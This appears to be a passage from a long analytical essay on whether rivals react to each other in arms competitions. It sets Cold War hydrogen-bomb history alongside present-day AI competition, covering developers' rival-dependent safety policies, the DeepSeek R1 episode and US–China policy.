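Two countries can both keep arming for reasons that have little to do with what the other does. The political scientist Graham Allison argued in the 1970s that decisions about weapons result from bargaining among armed services, officials and legislators, each with its own interests and routines. The enemy's behaviour affects the bargaining, but often as an argument that one group uses against another. Congressman Les Aspin put this more strongly in 1974, saying that the Defense Department's real competition was "the Army vs. the Navy".

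In his 1967 speech, for example, McNamara explained why missile defence would provoke the Soviet Union, then announced that the United States would build a limited system, supposedly against China. Krepon refers puzzled readers to a 1972 article by Halperin, who thought that President Johnson approved it to satisfy the Joint Chiefs and their supporters in Congress and to avoid giving the Republicans an issue in the 1968 election.

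Wohlstetter accepted that bureaucracy mattered but denied that it had to push spending up. Other departments compete for the same money, and some officials have the job of cutting budgets. The fall in American strategic spending after 1961 supports him, at least on total spending. Internal politics may explain which weapons a country buys better than it explains how much it spends.

Another explanation is what Barry Buzan, a British scholar of international relations, called the "technological imperative" in the 1980s, meaning the pressure that general technical progress puts on armed forces. Better electronics and materials keep appearing, partly from civilian industry, and a country that does not use them falls behind even if no rival has threatened it. Two countries working at the same technical frontier may then produce similar weapons a few years apart without either reacting to the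 other. McNamara also made a version of this argument in his speech when he described a "mad momentum" behind new nuclear weapons.

Technical momentum doesn't explain why governments abandon so many projects. Wohlstetter listed some that the United States had cancelled after spending heavily on them, including the XB-70 bomber and a nuclear-powered aircraft it worked on from 1951 to 1961. He also cited the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who argued in 1958 that new technology can reduce a country's need for more weapons. A treaty that forbids improvements may therefore push a country to build more of the old type.

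### Reactions in quality and in quantity

In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista compared how the two countries developed battlefield nuclear weapons. He argued that American innovations usually began with scientists and military officers, who then sought political support. The Soviet system was secretive and centralised and gave people lower down little chance to promote new ideas, so major innovations often had to wait until leaders ordered them, usually in response to something the Americans had done.

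The Soviet hydrogen bomb fits Evangelista's pattern well, since Beria acted on his scientists' advice only after Truman's announcement. That sequence also counts against Wohlstetter's statement that both countries had developed fusion weapons and rockets "in good part independently". Rockets fit the pattern less well, since the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile before the United States did.

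A 1995 study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment reached a similar conclusion. It found that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in quality, but that the number of weapons it built depended mainly on its defence industry, which wanted steady production. *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) adds that Soviet political leaders had little control over the commission that ran weapons procurement. If this is right, American restraint might have delayed new kinds of Soviet weapon but would have done much less to reduce the number of existing ones.

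The most extensive recent attack on the action-reaction argument, Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne's *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021), also quotes the 1995 study. It reviews American nuclear policy since the late 1960s and draws on interviews with former officials. They wrote it for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that favours modernising American nuclear forces, to answer critics who say that modernisation will start a new race. They argue that the United States did not lead the process, though they do not deny that the superpowers affected each other, and they report finding no evidence that American restraint brought restraint in return. Several of the people they interviewed cited a remark by Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

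Brown's remark sums up well how many American officials saw the 1970s, but it does not explain why the Soviet Union kept building. The Soviets could have been ignoring the United States or still catching up. The claim about restraint is also too sweeping. In 1991, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev answered President Bush's withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons with Soviet withdrawals. Official histories support a more moderate position. A classified RAND study of 1973 found responses so varied that no general model covered them, and a Pentagon history finished in 1981 described "complex patterns of mutual influence".

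A historian can ask whether Truman's announcement led to Beria's order without deciding whether the two countries were in an "arms race", a term whose usefulness is disputed. The strategist Colin Gray offered a widely used definition in 1971 but eventually concluded that the term cannot be "defined usefully", because nobody could show how an arms race differs from ordinary rivalry. Costlow and colleagues use his conclusion to argue that policymakers should drop the phrase.

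### Statistical tests

Economists have tried to measure reactions by estimating equations like Richardson's. They check whether a country's military spending rises faster when its rival's spending is higher, after allowing for the country's own past spending. In 2003 Paul Dunne, Eftychia Nikolaidou and Ron Smith found this pattern between India and Pakistan but little sign of it between Greece and Turkey, although both pairs are neighbours with a long history of hostility.

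It is harder to tell whether the United States and the Soviet Union responded to each other. Trachtenberg and colleagues quote Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute, who wrote in 1965 that changes in the two countries' military spending had "only a vaguely discernible correlation". The Soviet figures were estimates, and in 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went to defence. A study that used the old figures could have reached a different conclusion with the new ones.

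Even with perfect figures, the result would depend on how long a delay the test allows for. Between 1967 and 1972 the number of American intercontinental missiles stayed at about 1,000 while the Soviet number climbed past it. A test that compares changes in the same year finds no reaction, but one that allows for a delay of several years may find a strong one. It is also possible that both countries were responding to something else, such as a crisis over Berlin, rather than to each other's weapons.

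### Identifying a reaction

Anyone who claims that one country's arming caused another's should be able to answer four questions.

Anyone claiming that the superpowers responded to each other has to specify what increased. When the United States was adding missiles with multiple warheads, its strategic spending and total explosive power were falling while its number of offensive warheads was rising. The reaction therefore looks large if measured by warheads and absent if measured by budgets.

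A claim that one superpower reacted to the other also needs a plausible delay between the action and the response. Soviet officials needed only days to respond to Truman's announcement, because their first step was a decision on paper. New missiles take years to design and build, so a reaction in missile numbers should appear much later. The delay should be based on how long the work is known to take. Both superpowers were always building something, so a researcher who is free to choose any delay will always find an earlier action that seems to explain a later one.

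Evidence of intent is harder to find, and private documents are usually better evidence than public ones. Beria cited the American programme as a reason in his covering letter to Stalin, which was not meant to persuade the public or a legislature. Statements to a legislature are weaker evidence because a minister who wants money has a strong incentive to mention the enemy. Halperin and Stone pointed out that a government can make a small threat look large by choosing which secrets to release.

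Finally, anyone claiming that one superpower responded to the other has to say what it would have done otherwise. The best evidence is a plan made before the rival acted, which a researcher can compare with what the country did afterwards. According to Nitze, the American forecast of thousands of Soviet missile defence interceptors looked foolish by 1974 partly because the American response had persuaded Moscow not to build them. Soviet plans from the early 1960s could show whether Moscow had ever meant to build that many, but Nitze relied on his memory of American estimates and on what the Soviet Union eventually deployed.

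## Whether AI developers and governments respond to one another

Judging whether one AI developer or government reacted to another requires answering the same four questions as for the superpowers: what increased, how long a response should take, what shows intent, and what would have happened otherwise. The last question is easier to answer for AI companies, because they often announce plans before they act, and anyone can compare the plans with what they did. Dates alone are even weaker evidence than in the Cold War, because large developers release something every few weeks, so almost any release comes soon after a rival's.

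### What kind of competition this is

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. She sorted the 43 she kept into four groups: early attempts to control new technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. In the security group, the scholars who reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole still think an arms race is possible in military AI. For other kinds of AI, they prefer looser phrases such as "technology race" or other comparisons. One of them, Joslyn Barnhart, uses the American and Soviet space programmes to argue that prestige can drive a technological contest.

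Hatz does not count how many of the 43 works reject the phrase, and she mainly cites one 2019 article for the point. But the view is common outside her sample. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025), lists six other works that challenge the arms race story.

Rejecting the label "arms race" does not settle premise 1, because two companies that sell accounting software may each react to everything the other does without being in an arms race. The more important question is how the reasons for reacting differ from those of 1949.

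AI developers earn money from each advance, whatever their rivals are doing. The Atomic Energy Commission earned nothing from a hydrogen bomb, and the main reason to build one was what the Soviet Union might do. In Richardson's equations, the commercial incentive is a large g, the amount each side adds regardless of the other. It makes reactions harder to detect because a company would have improved its model anyway. It can also make reactions faster, since customers can switch to a better model within a day. A company that withholds a model may also send its customers' money to the rival it is worried about. Truman did not face this problem, because giving up the hydrogen bomb would not have meant funding the Soviet one.

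A nuclear stockpile can also be large enough, as McNamara's figure of 400 weapons implied. Once a country has enough weapons, it can ignore some of what its rival adds, as the United States did when it stopped at about 1,000 intercontinental missiles. Developers and governments have not agreed on such a figure for AI. Even the leading company would benefit from a model that is twice as good at programming, and it could use that model to build the next one.

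Some people think competition in AI has a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use "race" only for a contest with a clear end point, and remark that "there is no GDP race". For AGI, the end point would be a system powerful enough to let its owner dominate everyone else. If such a system is possible, coming second would be a disaster, so governments have a strong reason to react to any sign of a rival's progress. If it is not, the losers can catch up later, so they have much less to fear from losing.

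In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a country destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike, or to protect it from retaliation. If so, even a country with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Nuclear weapons would therefore limit the advantage of leading in AI, and a government that agreed with Fearon would have less reason to panic about falling behind. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that stability depends on what leaders believe, so the fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were impossible.

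The biggest difference from the nuclear arms race may be that private companies make most of the choices in AI. Truman and Stalin decided whether their countries would build the hydrogen bomb, whereas AI companies decide what to train and when to release it, and governments influence them through funding, regulation and chip export controls. Competition between companies may therefore have little to do with competition between countries. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, would have reason to watch each other even if China had no AI industry.

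Companies can also cite a foreign rival when they lobby their own government. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, quoted by Abiri, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI used the contest with China to argue against rules on training AI with copyrighted material. Allison described the same tactic in the Cold War, when armed services cited the enemy in arguments against each other. OpenAI may believe what it wrote, but it was asking the government for a favour, so the submission is weak evidence of its motives.

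It is also hard to separate the military contest, to which scholars do apply the phrase, from the rest of the competition in AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who write in the same collection as Fearon, point out that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe. Military and civilian AI are closely mixed and often do the same thing. A government that sees a rival's companies improve cannot tell how much of the improvement is a threat, so it may react to all of it.

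### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have written down in advance how they would react. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for models that reach certain levels of capability in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or speeding up AI research. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

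One clause deals with a rival that releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower its own requirements, on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to show this.

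Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The last condition prevents developers from endlessly weakening their safeguards in response to one another. If every developer adopted the clause and kept to it, each would have to stay more careful than the company it was responding to, so none could fall below the least careful company. But they could all weaken their safeguards a great deal if that company took almost no precautions.

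The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous model, a second one adds less danger than the first did. Five companies could each honestly conclude that their own model added little risk, even if the five together added a lot. OpenAI's safety advisers also take into account the existing risk from other companies' models when they decide whether the safeguards on a new model are good enough, and the four conditions do not apply to that decision.

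The clause shows that OpenAI was prepared to react, but not that it has. The company presented the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) as a way of "responding to shifts in the frontier landscape". It promised to announce any use of the clause, so outsiders should at least learn when and why it was used.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its main safety policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy's first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The new policy replaced this commitment with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

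The two lists differ a good deal. For AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic promises on its own to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to a wider range of uses. For the industry, it recommends protection good enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to misuse the model or steal it. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the industry list unilaterally. An appendix commits it to follow the list when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

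OpenAI has said it may take fewer precautions if a rival is careless, while Anthropic has promised to take more if its rivals are careful. Anthropic's promise of reciprocal restraint can help only if another developer also shows restraint.

Anthropic's stated reason is a clear case of action and reaction. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

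It is harder to say which event Anthropic was reacting to. Anthropic writes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". So it changed its promises because of something rivals might do, which is the kind of reaction McNamara warned about.

A company's stated reasons are also limited evidence of its intent, because a company that finds an old promise expensive would rather blame its competitors than the expense. Part of Anthropic's rewrite had nothing to do with competitors. Anthropic explains that AI is changing too fast for it to say in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, so it asks developers to argue their case instead of meeting fixed levels.

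There is even some dispute about what developers had promised before. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which said developers would delay work if necessary until protections were ready. The commenter admitted this did not explicitly mention a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to read it as making an exception when rivals did not delay. If the exception had always been there, version 3 made the policy clearer without changing it much.

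Both companies say in their written safety policies that rivals influence those policies, which is good evidence that they do. Whether rivals also influence conduct is a separate question. Miles Brundage, an independent researcher who previously worked on policy at OpenAI, argues in his paper for Kreps and colleagues that they already do. He writes that fierce competition gives companies and countries a reason to cut corners on safety and security, and that this is already visible in the commercial sector.

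### Releases and prices

The clearest case of one AI company reacting to another is probably Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Google had shown a similar chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had kept it from the general public, partly because its executives feared that false answers would damage the company's reputation. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's management declared a "code red", and on 6 February 2023 the company announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA.

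This case provides good evidence on all four questions. Google released a product it had been holding back, and did so in about ten weeks, a plausible time for preparing a chatbot that mostly existed. The alarm inside the company shows that the response was intentional. Google had already held LaMDA back for 18 months, so it would probably have continued to do so, at least for a while. But the release shows only that Google became less cautious, not that its technology improved any sooner.

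Three years later the two companies' roles were reversed. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and early in December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared his own code red, telling staff to delay work on advertising and other products and focus on ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Altman's instruction is good evidence that OpenAI shifted its effort in response to Google, but the release of GPT-5.2 is not good evidence that OpenAI developed more capable models sooner as a result. OpenAI had released its previous model only a month before, so GPT-5.2 was probably well advanced when Gemini 3 appeared. Gemini 3 may have brought its release forward by days or weeks.

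Chinese companies react to each other just as quickly. In May 2024 DeepSeek released a model at a very low price. By the end of the month, Alibaba had cut some of its prices by as much as 97 per cent and Baidu had made two of its models free. Prices are easy to change, and these cuts were clearly a response to DeepSeek's. But we can learn little about research from a price war, which could speed research up by bringing in users or slow it down by using up money.

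These cases fit the regression described earlier, which found no sign that stronger rivals lead developers to produce stronger new models. Companies respond to each other within days or weeks on matters they can decide quickly, such as release dates, prices and what to hold back. A new generation of models takes many months to develop, and by the time one appears, it is hard to tell what the company would have built regardless of its rivals.

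### The American response to DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem at length before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model at the time, at a much lower price. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Donald Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries". Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

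The following weeks look like a strong American reaction, but much of what happened had been planned before.

| Date in 2025 | What Americans did | What came before R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety | The Republican platform had promised this in July 2024 |
| 21 January | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years | Builders had been working on the first site, in Texas, since 2024 |
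| 23 January | Trump ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI | The same platform had promised to support AI development |
| 24 January | Meta said it would invest $60 billion to $65 billion that year | Meta had told investors in October 2024 to expect significant growth |
| 31 January | OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model | OpenAI had announced it in December for the end of January |

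Altman's promise to bring releases forward therefore does not explain the release that came four days later. The spending plans are no better as evidence of a reaction, because a company needs a year or more to plan and build a large data centre and cannot have designed a $500 billion programme in response to a model released the day before.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek's release should have raised or lowered American companies' spending. Investors sold Nvidia's shares because they thought DeepSeek had shown that good models needed fewer chips. If the investors had been right, American companies would have reacted by spending less. As Wohlstetter objected in the case of missiles, if both higher and lower spending count as a reaction, the claim that rivals react to each other cannot be disproved.

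OpenAI did change one thing soon after R1 that it had no public plan to change. It had not published the weights of a new language model since 2019. On 31 January, when users asked about this in a public question session, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy. At the end of March he announced an open-weight model, and the company released two in August. R1 is a plausible cause, because Altman's answer came during the excitement about DeepSeek, and six years of closed models suggest that OpenAI would otherwise have kept its weights private. If R1 was the cause, a follower's release led the leader to give away some of its technology, which the nuclear case would not lead one to expect.

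### What Washington did

The most direct American call for an AI race came in November 2024, two months before DeepSeek released its R1 model. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for acquiring AGI. The commission was reacting to a general belief that China wanted AGI first, not to DeepSeek's model. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in a widely read essay that the free world's survival would depend on winning the race.

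A recommendation is also much weaker evidence than a programme. Truman's decision led to a reactor programme, a second weapons laboratory and a test within three years. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, and his order compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the mission is an effort to use AI in scientific research, not a secret government effort to build AGI.

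American officials have reacted more by ending policies than by starting new ones. Trump's order of 23 January 2025 asked for an AI plan within 180 days, and the administration published one that July with "Winning the Race" in its title. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have banned state regulation of AI for ten years. Abiri reports that supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose to China. Congress did not enact the ban.

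Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. He thinks this belief produces "mutually assured deregulation", in which each country's attempt to get ahead leaves all of them less safe. He gives strong evidence of what American officials and companies say, but it does not establish that China made them want fewer rules. Abiri also observes that technology companies prefer freedom to accountability and that politicians prefer simple stories. Companies that dislike regulation would have argued against it even without a Chinese rival, though perhaps with less success.

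His idea also implies that other governments will give up their rules in turn. China has not obviously done so. In September 2025, two months after the American plan, it began requiring companies to label AI-generated content.

American chip policy fits the pattern of a race even less well. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. In April 2025, three months after R1's release, it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. By July it had let sales resume, and in December it agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see this repeated loosening as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. Commercial motives again help to explain the difference from 1949, when no American company was losing billions of dollars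 because of limits on nuclear exports to the Soviet Union.

### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, makes the most direct argument that China is not racing. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, he adds that neither China's public rhetoric nor the public evidence about its investment supports that story.

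Rendall and colleagues agree, though they are judging only what China says and does in public. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that governments imposed in the nuclear arms race. They think some Americans sincerely believe in the race and others may be exaggerating it on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and they compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat.

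Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave three signs in 2025 that no race to AGI had begun, and the signs differ in strength:

- **Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI.** This holds up fairly well for China. In January 2025 it set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion, while Meta alone planned to invest at least $60 billion that year. The fund understates the Chinese effort, though, because local governments and state banks also pay for AI.
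- **Researchers still moved between countries.** This was already becoming less true. In early 2025 the Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.
- **Many of the best models were open-weight.** This is the weakest sign. A company that is behind loses little by publishing a model that is not the world's best, and it may win users. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model when it came out in September 2025.

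Chinese government plans can support either reading. In 2017 the State Council set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which is probably where OpenAI's date comes from. The plan opens by noting that the major developed countries were treating AI as a strategy for national power, so the State Council was certainly watching the United States. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about use, with targets for how widely people and businesses should adopt AI by 2027 and 2030. A government that thought the first superintelligence would decide everything would probably have different priorities.

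The clearest Chinese reaction to the United States is in chips. In May 2024, 19 months after the first broad American chip restrictions, China set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan. It would very likely have done so anyway, since it had already set up phases of about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and about 204 billion in 2019. But the restrictions may explain why the third phase was about 69 per cent larger than the second, whereas the second was 47 per cent larger than the first.

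People who think China is racing can point to its companies' ambitions, though these do not show that China has a national programme. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate aim. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge the change by citing, as a contrary view, an NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. But OpenAI and Meta have stated similar goals, and few people would conclude from this alone that the American government had committed itself to building superintelligence.

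Much of the disagreement is over what "race" means. Kreps and colleagues mention an article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre that counts five different races between the United States and China. China could be competing hard to sell AI abroad, put it into factories and make its own chips without trying to reach superintelligence first. There is plenty of evidence for that kind of competition, but it doesn't show that China is racing to superintelligence.

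### Why the answer matters

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the choice with a simple game. After they have allowed for the dangers of racing and for the chance that winning would not bring complete domination, a country's results look like this, with higher numbers being better:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| The country races | 3 | 1 |

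They warn that only the order of the numbers in the table means anything. Even so, racing is never worse for a country than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. If the rival's choice were fixed, the country would have no reason to hold back.

The case for restraint at this point therefore depends on premise 1. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the rival would race if the country raced. Racing is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 on average. Holding back is worth more only if it reduces that chance to below 40 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe it would reduce the chance substantially, because a country that races may convince its rival that racing is necessary to avoid domination and that mutual restraint is impossible. They decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is. They also think the benefits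 of cooperation, which the table leaves out, make holding back more attractive.

Whether China is racing now matters less than whether American behaviour affects what it does next. Rendall and colleagues make this point explicitly, warning that even if China is holding back today, it could be drawn in once enough people believe there is a race.

The China they describe resembles the Soviet Union of 1949, whose leaders did not act on their scientists' advice about the hydrogen bomb until Truman had announced his decision. If the comparison holds, an American AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project could likewise prompt Chinese leaders to act. But nobody in Washington in 1949 could have known that Soviet leaders were hesitating, and historians learned it only when the archives opened some 40 years later. Public evidence about what Chinese leaders have decided may be just as poor, although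 outsiders have a better chance this time because very large computing projects are harder to hide than the work of a few theorists.

Uncertainty pushes governments to assume the worst. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike aircraft or missiles, is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so each side may misjudge the other. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is the long period before AGI, when states are unsure of each other's abilities and intentions, and that faster and more open progress might be safer. Her proposal depends on openness as much as speed, but competition tends to reduce openness. OpenAI published long technical papers with its first large language models, but in its 2023 report on GPT-4 it left out the model's size and how it was trained, citing competition as one reason.

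People who doubt that China is racing think, as Wohlstetter did about the nuclear arms race, that other writers have repeated the story of a race without checking it. Wohlstetter used his doubt to argue against American restraint, while they use theirs to argue for it.

Wohlstetter reached the opposite policy from Ó hÉigeartaigh and from Rendall and colleagues because they doubt different things. Wohlstetter found that Americans had usually underestimated Soviet forces, and he denied that American weapons drove Soviet ones in any regular way. Ó hÉigeartaigh, like Rendall and colleagues, thinks that Americans exaggerate China's intentions. They all assume that American racing could drive China to race, and doubt only that it has done so yet.

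Wohlstetter also had a list of old forecasts to check against what happened, which the doubters lack. Someone could compile a similar list for AI from dated American predictions of Chinese spending, chip production and model quality. It might show that Americans overestimated China in some respects and, as the shock over DeepSeek suggests, underestimated it in others. It would still not cover China's intentions, which are what Ó hÉigeartaigh and his critics disagree about.

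## How capability passes from leader to follower, in bombs and in AI

Premise 3 is that the leader's work helps the rival. This can be true even if the rival ignores the leader's intentions, and how much it matters depends on how much of the rival's progress comes from the leader. American work on the hydrogen bomb could have reached Soviet scientists through a spy, through radioactive debris from American tests, or just through the news that such a bomb had worked. AI developers can learn from each other in similar ways, and also in ways that were not available to bomb designers.

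### What Fuchs gave away

Klaus Fuchs worked at Los Alamos from 1944 until June 1946. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, report that the information he gave the Soviet Union probably brought its atomic bomb forward by a year or two. He could pass on only what American scientists believed about the hydrogen bomb when he left, and most of that was wrong.

Hirsch and Mathews used a freedom of information request to get most of a top-secret history that Hans Bethe wrote for senior officials in May 1952. Bethe described how the classical Super design had collapsed within months of Truman's decision. Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated that it would need far more tritium than Teller's group had assumed, and Ulam and Fermi then found that the reaction would probably die out even if it started. Bethe concluded that the 1946 programme had been wrong on every important point, and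 that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure".

Bethe wrote the history partly to rebut Teller's complaint that Los Alamos had been too slow, but the Soviet record largely supports him. The Soviet government's order of February 1950 included a version of the classical Super, and the design that eventually worked was different.

But even a wrong design can help a follower. His description of the American plans led Moscow to set up the group in which Sakharov thought of the layer cake, so some of the best Soviet physicists were working on the problem almost two years before Truman's announcement.

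Bethe's judgement may not apply to everything Fuchs knew. In May 1946 Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann filed a patent on a different scheme, which American scientists later tried in the George test. Hirsch and Mathews trace Teller's 1951 breakthrough partly to George. If Fuchs passed on this scheme too, Soviet scientists may have had part of the answer for years without recognising it.

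### Debris and the news of success

Bethe thought the Americans had found the working design for the hydrogen bomb through a series of accidents, and in 1952 he wrote that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had taken a similar course. Three years later the Soviet Union tested a bomb of the same kind. Hirsch and Mathews suggest that Soviet scientists learned from Mike, the American test of November 1952. They argue that a good laboratory could have worked out the principle that made the bomb possible from Mike's debris, which spread through the atmosphere, where other countries could collect it.

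Several people who knew the programme thought so too. Vannevar Bush told the Oppenheimer hearing in 1954 that he was sure Mike had helped the Russians, because Americans had learned from the debris of the 1949 Soviet test what type of bomb it was and how it was built. Oppenheimer said that he and his fellow advisers had expected the Russians to "get a lot of information out of it". York made the same argument and pointed to Kurchatov's interest in fallout from American tests. In 1987 Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the Soviet Union would have needed about three years to understand the debris and build a bomb.

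All of this evidence concerns what Soviet scientists could have learned. Hirsch and Mathews admit that they do not know whether the Soviet Union used the debris, and Bethe told them he could not prove that it did.

Soviet scientists later said that they had not learned the design of the hydrogen bomb from the fallout of Mike, the American test of November 1952. Yuli Khariton, a leading bomb designer, recalled that Soviet research on fallout was not yet good enough to produce useful results, and that the information would not have revealed the design anyway. Andrei Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that he and Viktor Davidenko collected samples after Mike, but a chemist poured the concentrate down the drain by mistake. The dates support these accounts, though the scientists may have preferred to say that they invented the bomb themselves. In January 1954, 14 months after Mike, Soviet theorists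 still doubted that a two-stage bomb would work, which they would hardly have done if they had learned the American design from the debris.

The three-year interval is weak evidence for Hirsch and Mathews's argument, because it would be the same if the Soviet team had learned nothing from Mike and found the design in the spring of 1954, as the documents suggest.

The demonstration effect of the Bravo test in March 1954 helped Soviet scientists much more, and Sakharov's memoirs suggest they needed very little information from it. The size of the explosion alone convinced him that the Americans had a much better design than his.

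The Mike test had no such effect, because Soviet officials could not tell how powerful it had been. By the time of Bravo, the Soviet team could judge the test's power and had already sketched something close to the answer. A less prepared team would probably have learned much less from the same news.

### Britain as a follower

Britain was following an ally, so its case shows what can pass between countries that do not fear each other. In December 1953 Winston Churchill told President Eisenhower that Britain had no intention of developing hydrogen bombs, because the air force thought fission bombs would be enough for most targets. The American hydrogen bomb test Bravo took place on 1 March 1954. Within two weeks William Penney, who ran British bomb design, was briefing service chiefs and senior officials, and on 27 July the Cabinet agreed to build the weapon.

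The Soviet layer cake test came four months before Churchill's statement to Eisenhower, so it had not been enough to change British policy. Bravo is a more likely trigger, though ministers were not reacting to an American threat. They wanted Britain to remain a world power with some influence over American policy, and they hoped the weapon would persuade Washington to resume nuclear cooperation. They also worried that a test ban, which many people were demanding after Bravo, would leave Britain permanently behind.

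The Americans gave the British little help at first. Congress had cut off most nuclear cooperation in 1946, and British scientists had learned most of what they knew about the Super from the Los Alamos conference that year, which Fuchs had attended as part of the British team. They therefore started from the same failed design that he had given to Moscow.

The United States shared samples of debris from Soviet tests with Britain because it wanted a second opinion on them. Bethe recalled that British scientists told him in 1960 that debris from the Soviet test of November 1955 had given them the key idea for the hydrogen bomb. The history of the British programme suggests a smaller contribution. Penney had already proposed a bomb with several stages, but his team had only a vague idea of how it would work, and studying the debris helped clear up the confusion. Either way, Britain learned something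 from the samples about a design that the United States already knew and was keeping secret.

By April 1956 the British had a design recognisably like their later bombs. Their first test, in May 1957, did not perform as planned, but they succeeded that November with a 1.8-megaton explosion. The United States agreed to exchange weapon designs with them the following year, so the fullest transfer came only after Britain had shown that it could build such a bomb without it.

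Britain took 39 months to go from the Cabinet's decision to a successful hydrogen bomb test. The United States, with no example to follow, had taken 33 months from Truman's announcement to the Mike test. Britain was smaller and had fewer scientists, but its case suggests that knowing a bomb is possible saves less time than one might expect. The Chinese and French cases suggest the same. Both countries knew that hydrogen bombs worked, and Bethe noted that France had been well ahead of China in atomic bombs. But China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, 32 months after its first atomic test, and France did not test one until August 1968. Bethe called China's speed a puzzle he could not solve.

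### Reasoning models and DeepSeek

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of what are now called reasoning models. The company published the model's test scores but hid most of its reasoning and said little about its training. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reports that several other developers followed within months, sometimes using several times less computing power for training. The essay compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once someone had shown it was possible.

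DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known example. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the gap between o1-preview and R1 at 4.3 months. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its figure for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵, which it describes as speculative.

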